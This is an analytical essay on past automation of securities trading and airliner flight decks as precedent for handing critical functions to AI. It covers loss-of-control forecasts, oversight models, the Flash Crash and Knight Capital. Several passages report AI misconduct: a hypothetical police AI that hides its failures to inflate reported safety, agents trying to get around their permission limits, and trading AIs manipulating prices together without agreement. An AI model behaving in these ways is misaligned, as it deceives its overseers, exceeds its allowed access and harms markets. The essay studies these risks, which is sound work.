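# What past automation of critical functions tells us about handing control to AI

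## What is being forecast, and how to measure a hand-over of control

Automation means giving a machine a task that a person used to do. Companies and governments have already automated parts of *critical functions*, meaning tasks whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm, such as balancing a power grid or authorising a nuclear launch. Some researchers now expect societies to *delegate* these functions to artificial intelligence (AI), which here means letting a machine decide or act without a person approving each action. This prediction, called the AI delegation forecast from here on, depends both on what AI will be able to do and on how institutions behave once a machine can do an important job. Institutions faced that situation well before today's AI in securities trading, airliner flight decks, air traffic control, the electric grid, industrial plants and nuclear launch.

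### Four claims in one forecast

The forecast is that societies will delegate critical functions to AI, that they will do so fast, that the delegation will be almost complete, and that it will be hard to reverse. People who accept one of these claims don't always accept the others. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe a version that includes all of them except speed. They suppose that AI becomes capable enough to make it both possible and desirable to automate most of the economy's tasks, from managing critical infrastructure to running corporations. People might then not notice they were losing control until society depended almost entirely on AI systems and control was difficult or impossible to regain. Whittlestone and Clarke present this as a plausible worry, and on timing they say only that AI as capable as humans across a broad range of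 economically useful tasks might arrive this century.

Others expect the hand-over sooner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects AI in many critical systems, including military ones, "within a small number of years". He argues that competition will drive this, because a country that held back would leave its adversaries completely dominant. He expects the promise of a human "always in the loop" to be abandoned, as was the earlier assurance that nobody would connect AI to the internet. The same work quotes David Dalrymple, who thinks an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or a psychological hold over people, is perhaps one to five years away. Both forecasts are judgements about incentives, which also contributed to earlier hand-overs whose dates are known.

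The forecast matters most to the case for AI risk if progress is gradual. A *misaligned* AI system is one whose aims differ from what its operators want. In the best-known version of the danger, a single misaligned system gains intelligence so rapidly that it can act without anyone's permission. Under gradual progress, no system is that far ahead of the rest, so a misaligned one can cause a catastrophe only if people have first delegated important functions to it. Whittlestone and Clarke give the example of police who deploy AI to make communities safer. The system raises the *reported* sense of safety by driving down complaints and hiding its failures. People who discover this in a trial can switch the system off, but once such systems are integral to the running of society, correcting the problem may be impractical or impossible.

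Each claim therefore rules out a different safeguard. Slow delegation gives people time to find misalignment while the stakes are low, and partial delegation leaves someone in a position to notice it and refuse. Reversibility probably matters most, because a slow hand-over that nobody can undo has the same outcome as a fast one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how a hand-over of control can become hard to reverse. An organisation keeps its legal authority over a system and its physical access to the off switch, but has no workable alternative, so switching the system off would cause more disruption than anyone will accept. On this account, a hand-over is hard to reverse when people can't withdraw the delegation in practice, even if they have the formal right to. This outcome isn't inevitable, because independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition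 procedures make interruption less disruptive.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a serious objection to all of these forecasts: they extrapolate technical and economic trends and leave out how people respond. For example, he criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step over the economy, culture and the state. He says that every feedback loop in that scenario reinforces the risk and that people offer no meaningful opposition. He expects mobilisation, conflict and sometimes reversal. He seems right that the scenarios leave these responses out. But he calls his own historical analogies mainly heuristic, and the omission doesn't show that resistance usually works. Whether institutions have ever taken a critical function back from machines is a factual question.

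### "Already surrendered"

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, makes the bluntest appeal to precedent. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), an article from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from AI, quotes him: "In many ways we have already surrendered control to machines." He says AIs make over 85% of all stock trades and control power plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid, traffic lights and "in some cases" military nuclear response, by which he means the system known as "dead hand". He explains that people cannot react to ultrafast events, such as those in algorithmic trading, or keep thousands of variables in mind.

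Yampolskiy accepts this reliance as long as machines decide what people would have decided with enough intelligence, data and time. He worries about cases where machines would decide differently, and he thinks identifying those cases in advance is the unsolved problem of alignment.

Yampolskiy gives no source for the 85%, and a count of trades wouldn't settle who decided what the trading was for. His list also uses "control" for very different things. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn interviewed for the same article, points out that a person directing a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands. That person still commands the robot. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that it exists at several levels, so losing it at a lower level need not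 mean losing it at a higher one. Yampolskiy could therefore be right that people have handed over the detailed operations, even if they still set the goals. "Surrendered" also implies that nobody could take control back, and he offers no evidence for that. The six cases will test his statement almost item by item, except for traffic lights.

### Who acts, and who can stop the action

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines three standard terms for the person's role, and its definitions also work outside weapons. With a *human in the loop*, the machine stops and waits until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

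Scharre and Horowitz argue that such a label means nothing until someone names the task. Once activated, a land mine and a toaster both run on simple switches with no human in the loop, but their risks are very different. A self-driving car may steer itself while the passenger still picks the destination. Scharre and Horowitz also distinguish human supervision from the sophistication of the machine. A tripwire is as unsupervised as any learning system could be, so even old, simple machines can be precedents for delegation.

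The terms describe arrangements on paper, and practice can differ. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) treats a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to make a difference. Human Rights Watch said no such weapon existed yet and classed the defence systems then in service as automatic. But it reported doubts about how well people supervise systems such as the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The operator can veto the system's decision, but according to the military analyst Peter W. Singer, has about half a second to do so, and few operators are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgement. Official rules can be misremembered too. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) notes that Pentagon officials and world leaders often say American policy requires a human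 in the loop for autonomous weapons, when it does not.

The reluctance Singer describes is called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence says it is wrong. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) divide the resulting errors into omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. They class driver assistance as a case of omission. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, did not step in. Automation bias can also occur with unsophisticated technology. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736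 sub-postmasters for embezzlement, because people found theft by hundreds of postmasters easier to believe than a software fault. Kahn and colleagues think training, design and organisational rules can reduce the problem, but they say a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

Dividing a task into stages also helps show how much control has been handed over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At a flood barrier, for example, gauges read the water level (acquiring), a computer forecasts the surge (analysing), a duty officer decides to close the gates (choosing), and motors close them (acting). Machines do three of the four stages, and the officer still makes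 the decision. But an officer who sees only the forecast has little else to base that decision on, so automating the analysis can hand over much of the control even when a person makes the choice.

### Five questions and a measure

The same five questions go to every case:

1. What passed to machines? The answer has to name tasks and stages, since "trading" or "flying" is too broad.
2. How long did it take, from first working use to normal practice? Part of this is the date of any *enabling rule*, a law, certification or standard that permits or requires a machine to take over.
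3. How complete is the delegation?
4. What did people keep, and why? This is the *residual human role*: setting goals, monitoring, handling exceptions, bearing responsibility.
5. Has anyone reversed it? Here the *manual fallback* matters, meaning the ability to run the function by hand when the automation fails or somebody withdraws it.

The third question is the slippery one. A rough measure of completeness is

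C = Σ wᵢsᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of sub-task i that machines perform without approval, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that sub-task in the whole function, with all the weights adding up to 1. C is then 0 if people approve everything and 1 if they approve nothing. This is a device made for comparing these six cases. It is not an established index, and nobody should read a value of C as a measurement.

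Suppose, for example, that a city's water utility has four sub-tasks, with the machine shares given below. One analyst weights the sub-tasks by how many decisions each involves, and another by how much harm a failure in each would cause.

| Sub-task | Machine's share (s) | Weight by number of decisions | Weight by potential harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting pumps and valves | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
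| Forecasting demand and scheduling supply | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Responding to contamination alarms | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Cutting off a district | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| **C** | | **0.841** | **0.255** |

With the first set of weights, C = 0.665 + 0.160 + 0.016 + 0 = 0.841, and one analyst can report that machines run 84% of the city's water supply. With the second, C = 0.095 + 0.080 + 0.080 + 0 = 0.255, and the other can report that people still run about three quarters of it. The two analysts agree on every fact about the utility. A figure like Yampolskiy's 85% of trades is based on a count, as in the first set, but the argument about catastrophe requires weights closer to the second.

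Disagreement about the weights can change the conclusion only when the machine shares are uneven, because C is a weighted average and always lies between the lowest share and the highest. If machines did at least 90% of every sub-task, C would be at least 0.9 under any weights, and a claim of near-complete delegation would hold whichever sub-tasks one thought important.

Automation bias can also distort this measure. An officer who approves everything the machine proposes keeps sᵢ at zero, although the machine is in effect deciding. For approvals, it therefore helps to know how long the person has to decide, what else they can see, and how often they refuse.

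### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examines which tasks people keep after automation and whether they can still do them. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him whatever they could not work out how to automate. The machine takes the easy, regular work, and the person keeps an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks, along with the general duties of checking that the automation is working and taking over when it isn't.

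Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. Experienced operators may lose this skill after a long time spent only monitoring. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. And someone who has not been controlling the plant lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this, and arguably needs more skill than average because the problem is usually an uncommon one.

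Watching an automated system is no easier. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty arises when the computer is there because it decides faster and on more dimensions than a person can. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

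The paper reviews other people's studies and draws conclusions from them. It reports no new experiment and gives no figure for how quickly skills decay. It suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on simulators, although nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the paper recommends that the machine do it automatically. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

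Bainbridge's argument counts against a forecast of near-complete delegation, but it also supports the claim that delegation is hard to reverse and suggests that reversal gets harder with time. She expected substantial human involvement to last, partly because some modes of operation are not worth the cost of automating and partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. But she also warned that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A function may therefore be easiest to take back soon after the hand-over, while the people who used to run it are still at work. After that, somebody has to pay to maintain the skills, and the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because they so rarely need the operator.

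## Securities trading, from the exchange floor to algorithms

Securities trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds and contracts based on them, and it comes first in Yampolskiy's list of things people have surrendered. It involves at least four tasks: deciding what to buy or sell, splitting large orders into pieces the market can absorb, sending each piece to a marketplace (routing), and pairing it there with an order on the other side (matching). In US shares, machines took over almost all routing and matching between 1976 and 2007, and most of the splitting after 2001. They also decide a great many short-term trades, but people still decide much of what investors own.

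### From the floor to the server

In the early 1970s, an order for a share listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) went by telephone to a clerk on the floor and then on foot to the *specialist*, the exchange member responsible for keeping an orderly market in that share. In 1976 the NYSE introduced the Designated Order Turnaround system, which sent small orders electronically to the specialist's post. The specialist still chose how to fill them, so the exchange had automated only the delivery of orders. By the early 1990s most NYSE orders, by number, arrived this way, although floor brokers still carried the large ones.

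The NYSE took much longer to automate matching, although the technology already existed. The Toronto Stock Exchange began matching orders by computer in 1977, and private electronic venues such as Island did the same for Nasdaq shares in the 1990s. The NYSE did not offer automatic execution until 2000, and then only for orders of up to 1,099 shares. A customer could use it only once every 30 seconds for the same stock. The NYSE's Hybrid Market, phased in during 2006 and early 2007, removed those limits. In *Automation, Speed, and Stock Market Quality*, Hendershott and Moulton (2011) found that the change cut the time to fill an order at the market price from about ten seconds to less than one.

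A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares can't show the whole order without driving the price down. It used to hire a floor broker, who sold the shares gradually over the day, judging when to wait. An execution algorithm now does this. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes such an algorithm as a program that sets the time, price and quantity of each order in advance, often with no human intervention afterwards. These programs became more useful when US markets switched to decimal prices, a change completed in April 2001. The smallest price step fell from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent, so orders were spread over more prices, with fewer shares at each. Selling a large block then took many more small trades, and a person can't carefully place hundreds of those an hour.

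Computers were also choosing trades by the 1980s, when a group at Morgan Stanley used them to trade pairs of shares whose prices had drifted apart. *High-frequency trading* firms later applied the idea over much shorter periods. They trade with their own money, hold positions for seconds or minutes, and end most days with almost no holdings. At that speed nobody can approve each trade, so people write the strategy, limit how much it can lose, and watch the results.

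### Did the rules or the technology set the pace?

The fall in the NYSE's share of trading looks like strong evidence that the rules did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reported in its 2010 *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* that the NYSE handled 79% of the volume in its listed shares in January 2005 and 25% in October 2009. The SEC adopted Regulation NMS between those dates, in 2005, and it took full effect in 2007.

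Under the older rule, a market could not fill an order at a worse price than another exchange was displaying. This applied even when the better price was quoted by a specialist who might take many seconds to respond, by which time the price might be gone, so fast electronic markets had to wait for slow human ones. Regulation NMS still required markets to respect better prices, but only for quotes that a machine would fill immediately. Exchanges could keep people in the middle of each trade, but their quotes would lose this protection, so in practice Regulation NMS was an enabling rule. The NYSE proposed its Hybrid Market in 2004, while the SEC was still consulting on the new regulation.

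Other markets automated without this push. Nasdaq shares had never had the old protection for slow quotes, and electronic venues were already handling much of their volume before 2005, helped by SEC rules of 1997 that brought the venues' prices into the public quotes. Regulation NMS did not cover futures, yet the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) launched its E-mini contract on the S&P 500 share index as an electronic product in 1997 and closed most of its futures trading pits in 2015. Traders also found ways around rules that blocked automation. Christopher Steiner's *Automate This* (2012) describes how Nasdaq objected in 1987 to a computer that the trader Thomas Peterffy had wired into its terminal. Nasdaq required orders to come through the keyboard, so Peterffy's engineers built a machine that typed them.

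Technology and competition therefore seem to have been enough to automate matching eventually, while regulation determined how long an incumbent could delay it. The NYSE would probably have automated without Regulation NMS, but perhaps years later. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of regulation from that of technology and competition, since computers were also getting faster and the 2008 financial crisis raised trading volumes.

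Corporate bonds show that automation can be slow even when it is permitted and the technology exists. MarketAxess, an electronic platform for trading them, opened in 2000. More than twenty years later, the research firm Coalition Greenwich estimated that only around 40% of trading in the safer US corporate bonds was electronic. A large company has one main class of share but may have dozens of bonds, and many of them go days without a trade, so a program has few recent prices to work from. Much of the electronic trading also consists of an investor asking several dealers for a price on a screen instead of by telephone, and the investor still chooses among the answers.

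### What the percentages count

People often use the same name for three kinds of trading. Algorithmic trading covers any order whose details a computer sets, including the smaller orders that make up a pension fund's sale. High-frequency trading is the algorithmic trading that very fast firms do on their own account. AI trading, if the term means anything separate, is trading by systems that have learned their behaviour from data. An AI system might pick shares once a month and leave the buying to a person, which would be AI trading but not algorithmic or high-frequency trading.

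Suppose a fund manager decides to sell a million shares, an execution algorithm splits the order into 5,000 trades, and high-frequency firms buy all the shares. All 5,000 trades are algorithmic. High-frequency firms take part in every trade but account for half of the buying and selling, since the fund is the seller. A person makes the decision to sell, and AI may have no role.

The best-known figures for US shares come from TABB Group, a private consultancy, which estimated that high-frequency trading made up about 61% of volume in 2009 and 51% in 2012. However, TABB had published a figure of 73% in mid-2009. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) used regulators' data on 100 shares for May 2013 to calculate the proportion of high-frequency trading in two ways. One method counted only firms whose main business was high-frequency trading. The other counted any firm's trading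 in a share if the firm changed or cancelled its orders there fast enough, which brought in investment banks' high-speed trading desks and nearly doubled the result.

The evidence is better for futures, because CME requires firms to mark each order as manual or automated. CFTC economists Haynes and Roberts used those marks in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2015), which covered two years of trading from November 2012.

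| Who counted | Market and period | What they counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TABB Group | US shares, 2009 | High-frequency trading, by volume | about 61% |
| TABB Group | US shares, 2012 | High-frequency trading, by volume | about 51% |
| ESMA | EU shares, May 2013 | Value traded by specialist high-frequency firms | 24% |
| ESMA | EU shares, May 2013 | Value traded by any firm with very short-lived orders | 43% |
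| Haynes and Roberts | US currency futures, 2012–14 | Volume with an automated order on at least one side | almost 80% |
| Haynes and Roberts | US agricultural futures, 2012–14 | Volume with an automated order on at least one side | a little under 40% |

Counting trades with a machine on "at least one side" can give a much higher figure than counting the orders machines enter. If machines enter a share p of all orders, and orders meet at random, the proportion of trades with a machine on at least one side is 1 − (1 − p)². Machines then need to enter only about 55% of orders to be involved in 80% of trades. With p at 61%, TABB's figure for 2009, the result is 85%, the same number Yampolskiy gives for stock trades made by AIs. The match may be a coincidence, and orders don't really meet at random, but the calculation shows how easily a figure of that size can arise without AI deciding anything.

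His claim is therefore believable as a count of trades in which a computer took some part, and may even be too low. But no measurement supports the claim that AIs *make* 85% of trades. The SEC's regular public data on market structure cover things like cancelled orders and very small trades, and do not record whether a person or a program chose the trade. The same confusion of "automated" with "AI" appears in *Rickards on Existential AI Risks* (Sharp, 2025), a blog post that reports the financial commentator Jim Rickards's estimate that 95% of NYSE volume is automated and his conclusion that "trading has been handed over to AI". Sharp's own summary is more careful and attributes only a growing part of that volume to new AI algorithms.

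The completeness measure C depends on d, the unknown machine share for deciding what to trade. This calculation uses machine shares of 1 for routing, 1 for matching and, as a guess, 0.9 for splitting large orders. With equal weights, C lies between 0.73 and 0.98. If deciding what to trade carries 0.7 of the weight and the other tasks 0.1 each, C could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.99. Trading is close to fully automated for someone who cares about how shares change hands, but the published percentages give little information about who chooses what to own.

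### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs the episode. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. People chose the size of the sale and the program to execute it. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. The company had once made a sale of similar size using a mixture of manual orders and algorithms that did consider price and time, which took more than five hours.

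The volume rule assumes that heavy trading means many willing buyers. But volume also rises when the same contracts pass back and forth between fast traders, and the program's own sales can set that off. A simple model shows the effect. Let everyone else trade B contracts a minute, let the program sell S, and let each contract it sells change hands m times, counting the first sale, before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. Total volume is B + mS, and the rule settles where S = 0.09(B + mS), which gives

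S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09m)

With B at 10,000, the program's sales level off at 989 contracts a minute if each contract changes hands once, 1,636 if five times and 9,000 if ten times. If m is above about 11, sales grow every minute until the order runs out. The model is far cruder than a real market, but the staff found this kind of re-trading. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

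At 2:45:28 a safeguard in CME's system stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and prices steadied soon after trading resumed. Nobody had time to order the pause, and the people watching could hardly have understood the situation in five seconds. The pause worked because CME had decided in advance how large a fall should trigger it.

A second crisis hit individual shares, and people played a larger part in it. Many trading firms had systems that paused trading automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could judge whether it was safe to continue. Some staff then reduced their trading, and a significant number withdrew completely. This was prudent for each firm but left fewer buyers in the market. Others switched to manual trading, but with volume up almost tenfold they could cover only some of their usual shares. More than 20,000 trades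 went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a cent a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

How much the fund's order was to blame is still disputed. In WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*, a columnist was disappointed that regulators had traced the crash to a single trade. CME Group said its futures market had been a moderating influence, and was deeper and more resilient than the market for the main share fund tracking the same index. CME had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its comparison of price ranges does support the narrower claim that its market was deeper. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, over large orders he had placed that day without intending them to be filled. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

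Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The flash crash*, compared E-mini transaction records for 6 May with those of the previous three days and found that high-frequency firms' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. The firms' programs seem to have been behaving normally, which is in one respect more worrying than a malfunction, because testing each program separately would not have found anything wrong.

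### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The failure at Knight Capital was an ordinary software fault. Knight was a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill them. The SEC describes what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

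SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 it set out to install new code on eight servers, reusing the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and without the counter it kept sending child orders after the parent orders were full.

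Knight turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions (shares it had sold without owning). It ultimately lost over $460 million.

People were on the loop throughout. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails naming the fault, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise an alarm, could not block orders, and ran late when volume was high. The technology staff misread the fault and tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those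 servers too and made the losses worse.

Knight's case closely fits Bainbridge's warning that an operator must diagnose an uncommon problem in a hurry. Fading manual skill had little to do with it, since a skilled floor trader could not have helped that morning. The firm needed a rule about when to disconnect, and the SEC found that it had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident.

The Knight case also has little to do with AI. An article by the Future of Life Institute mentions it while discussing how AI systems might undermine markets. But the analyst it quotes, who said "Computers do what they're told", was describing a program that had learned nothing and was following old instructions exactly. The case is a better precedent for how quickly a delegated task can go wrong than for machines with aims of their own.

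### Automatic brakes, and very little going back

After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges introduced rules in 1988 to halt trading across the market in sharp falls. Following the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on a pause for individual shares. The first version stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. From April 2013, price bands replaced it. Shares can't trade outside a band around their recent average price, typically 5% either way for the largest companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

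In November 2010 the SEC adopted a separate measure for brokers, the market access rule. It requires a broker to have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed preset limits on credit and capital. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight had been subject to the rule for over a year when it failed, and its chief executive had signed a certificate, though a defective one. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The settlement also required an outside consultant to review how Knight's capital limits connected to its order entry "on an automated, pre-trade basis".

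Regulators responded to failed automation mainly by adding more of it, rather than by requiring a person to approve large orders or slowing the market until people could follow it. People still set limits beforehand and took responsibility afterwards, which included the power to cancel trades. This power makes mistakes in trading unusually easy to reverse. Exchanges could undo the most absurd trades of 6 May because a share sale is an entry in a record. Knight, however, had to bear its own losses.

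Automatic trading pauses also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 US shares and funds. Funds that hold many shares became hard to price because so many of those shares had stopped trading.

The NYSE had kept a way to hand trading back to people. If a share's price moved too quickly, the exchange's Hybrid Market could slow electronic trading in that share and let the specialist's successor run an auction. On 6 May 2010 this happened in many shares at once. But Regulation NMS protected only automatic quotes, so other markets could ignore the NYSE's slow ones and keep trading. Although the regulators' staff did not rank this among the main causes of that day's crash, it shows that one exchange can't restore human control for the whole market while its competitors stay automatic.

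No large stock market seems to have returned to manual matching as its normal practice. The pandemic forced the NYSE to close its floor on 23 March 2020 and trade entirely by computer for two months before the floor partly reopened. The closest case to a reversal was at the London Metal Exchange, where dealers sitting in a ring set metal prices by shouting. The exchange closed the ring in March 2020 and proposed in 2021 to make the closure permanent. After some members and industrial users objected, it reopened the ring that September to set its main daily prices, while closing prices stayed electronic. The ring had been shut for only eighteen months, the dealers were still in business, and enough customers wanted them back, none of which was true of share trading by 2010.

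### How much autonomy firms give AI

Financial firms have been much more cautious with recent AI than these precedents might suggest. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, survey firms about AI every two years. The 2024 edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, found that 75% of firms were using AI. The Stack reported that about one in 50 uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Another 55% involved some automated decision-making, and about a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions.

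By the next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), adoption had reached 86% of the 196 firms that responded. The new questions covered AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 80% of respondents had deployed agents, mostly to recommend actions that people then decided on and carried out, and that 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or make similar high-impact decisions, even counting planned uses.

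Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) bases its detailed findings on 105 full responses, so 2% is about two firms. It notes that these findings describe only the firms that took part. The one in 50 from 2024 and the 2% from 2026 don't show that autonomy has stood still, because the first is a share of AI uses and the second is a share of firms.

Other surveys report more autonomy, but they may define it more loosely. In a Cloud Security Alliance study reported by CIO Dive, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and 93% of those firms, or about 58% of the total, gave them autonomy. "Autonomy" there could include an agent that files documents unaided, whereas the UK figure is for *broad* autonomy. In Hong Kong, 30% of institutions were using agents, in some cases for trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, a news report on a 2026 survey by the securities regulator.

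JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all bar AI agents from making trading decisions on their own, according to Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*, a Vietnamese news report. In the same report, Ron Minsky, co-head of technology at the trading firm Jane Street, describes agents trying to get around the limits on their permissions as a serious security problem. The report also describes a Wharton School study which found that AI trading programs could end up manipulating prices together without any agreement or communication.

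This caution probably arises because a system that learns its own strategy gives a firm less to test against. The industry has let conventional programs decide trades for decades, but somebody wrote down what those programs should do, so a firm could test them against a specification, as Knight failed to do. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised this kind of concern in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, about the possible future use of "deep trading agents" built on neural networks. He warned that their incentives could diverge from the public good and that they could make markets more brittle and correlated.

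This caution may not last, because firms already doubt that approving each action is practical. At industry discussions summarised in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants said that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a Bank-run expert group suggested that firms might set circuit breakers in advance for higher-risk uses. The Hong Kong regulator similarly wants people to stay accountable and able to intervene, with controls in proportion to what a system is allowed to do, but does not require a person to approve every output or action.

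## The airliner flight deck, automated but still crewed by two pilots

A long-distance airliner of the early 1950s might carry five people on its flight deck: a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer to manage the engines, a navigator and a radio operator. Large passenger jets now need only two pilots, and machines do most of the routine flying. Aviation began automating decades before the stock exchanges did, but every airline flight still has pilots at the controls.

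### What passed to machines

In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past the judges of a safety competition near Paris with his hands in the air, while gyroscopes kept the aircraft level. By the mid-1930s airlines were using autopilots to hold an aircraft's heading and its attitude (its angle to the horizon). In September 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic without its crew touching the flying controls, even for take-off and landing. Nearly eighty years later, airline pilots still fly take-offs themselves, so a first demonstration is evidently a poor guide to when a practice will become normal.

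Machines took over navigation in stages. Autopilots of the 1950s could track a radio beam from one beacon to the next. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, had an inertial navigation system, which works out the aircraft's position from its accelerations. This left a navigator with little to do. On the Boeing 767, from 1982, pilots could enter the whole route, and a flight management computer would steer along it and work out economical speeds and altitudes.

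Landing in fog was automated because pilots couldn't do it by hand. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers at Heathrow in June 1965. By 1969 the French airline Air Inter was landing passengers in fog this way. Automatic landing requires precise radio beams at the airport and special training for the crew. Pilots set up the landing, watch it and abandon it if something looks wrong. In good weather they usually land by hand.

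Engine control was also automated. Early autothrottles, which set engine power, were useful mainly on the approach to landing, but by 1980 some could work for the whole flight. From 1984 some Boeing 757s had engines under full digital control, in which the pilot uses a lever to request power and a computer sets how much fuel the engine burns.

The Airbus A320, in service since 1988, is a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, in which the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising the nose until the wing stalls (loses lift). Boeing's 777, introduced in 1995, is also fly-by-wire, but its controls get heavier near a limit, and a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it. Airlines have flown both designs for three decades, so safe fly-by-wire flight doesn't seem to require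 giving the computer final authority.

### How the flight engineer lost the third seat

Airlines dropped radio operators and navigators fairly easily, but removing the flight engineer took decades. The flight engineer began as a travelling mechanic. Pan American put one aboard its Fokkers in 1933 because it flew to parts of Latin America with few repair facilities, according to Nick Komons, historian of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its staff magazine, FAA's *World* (1981). After the Second World War the engineer mainly managed a crowded panel. Pilots pointed out that the two-engined DC-3 had 188 items needing their attention and the four-engined DC-6 had 445. Lockheed's Constellation had 629, but Lockheed made the flight engineer responsible for 395 of them.

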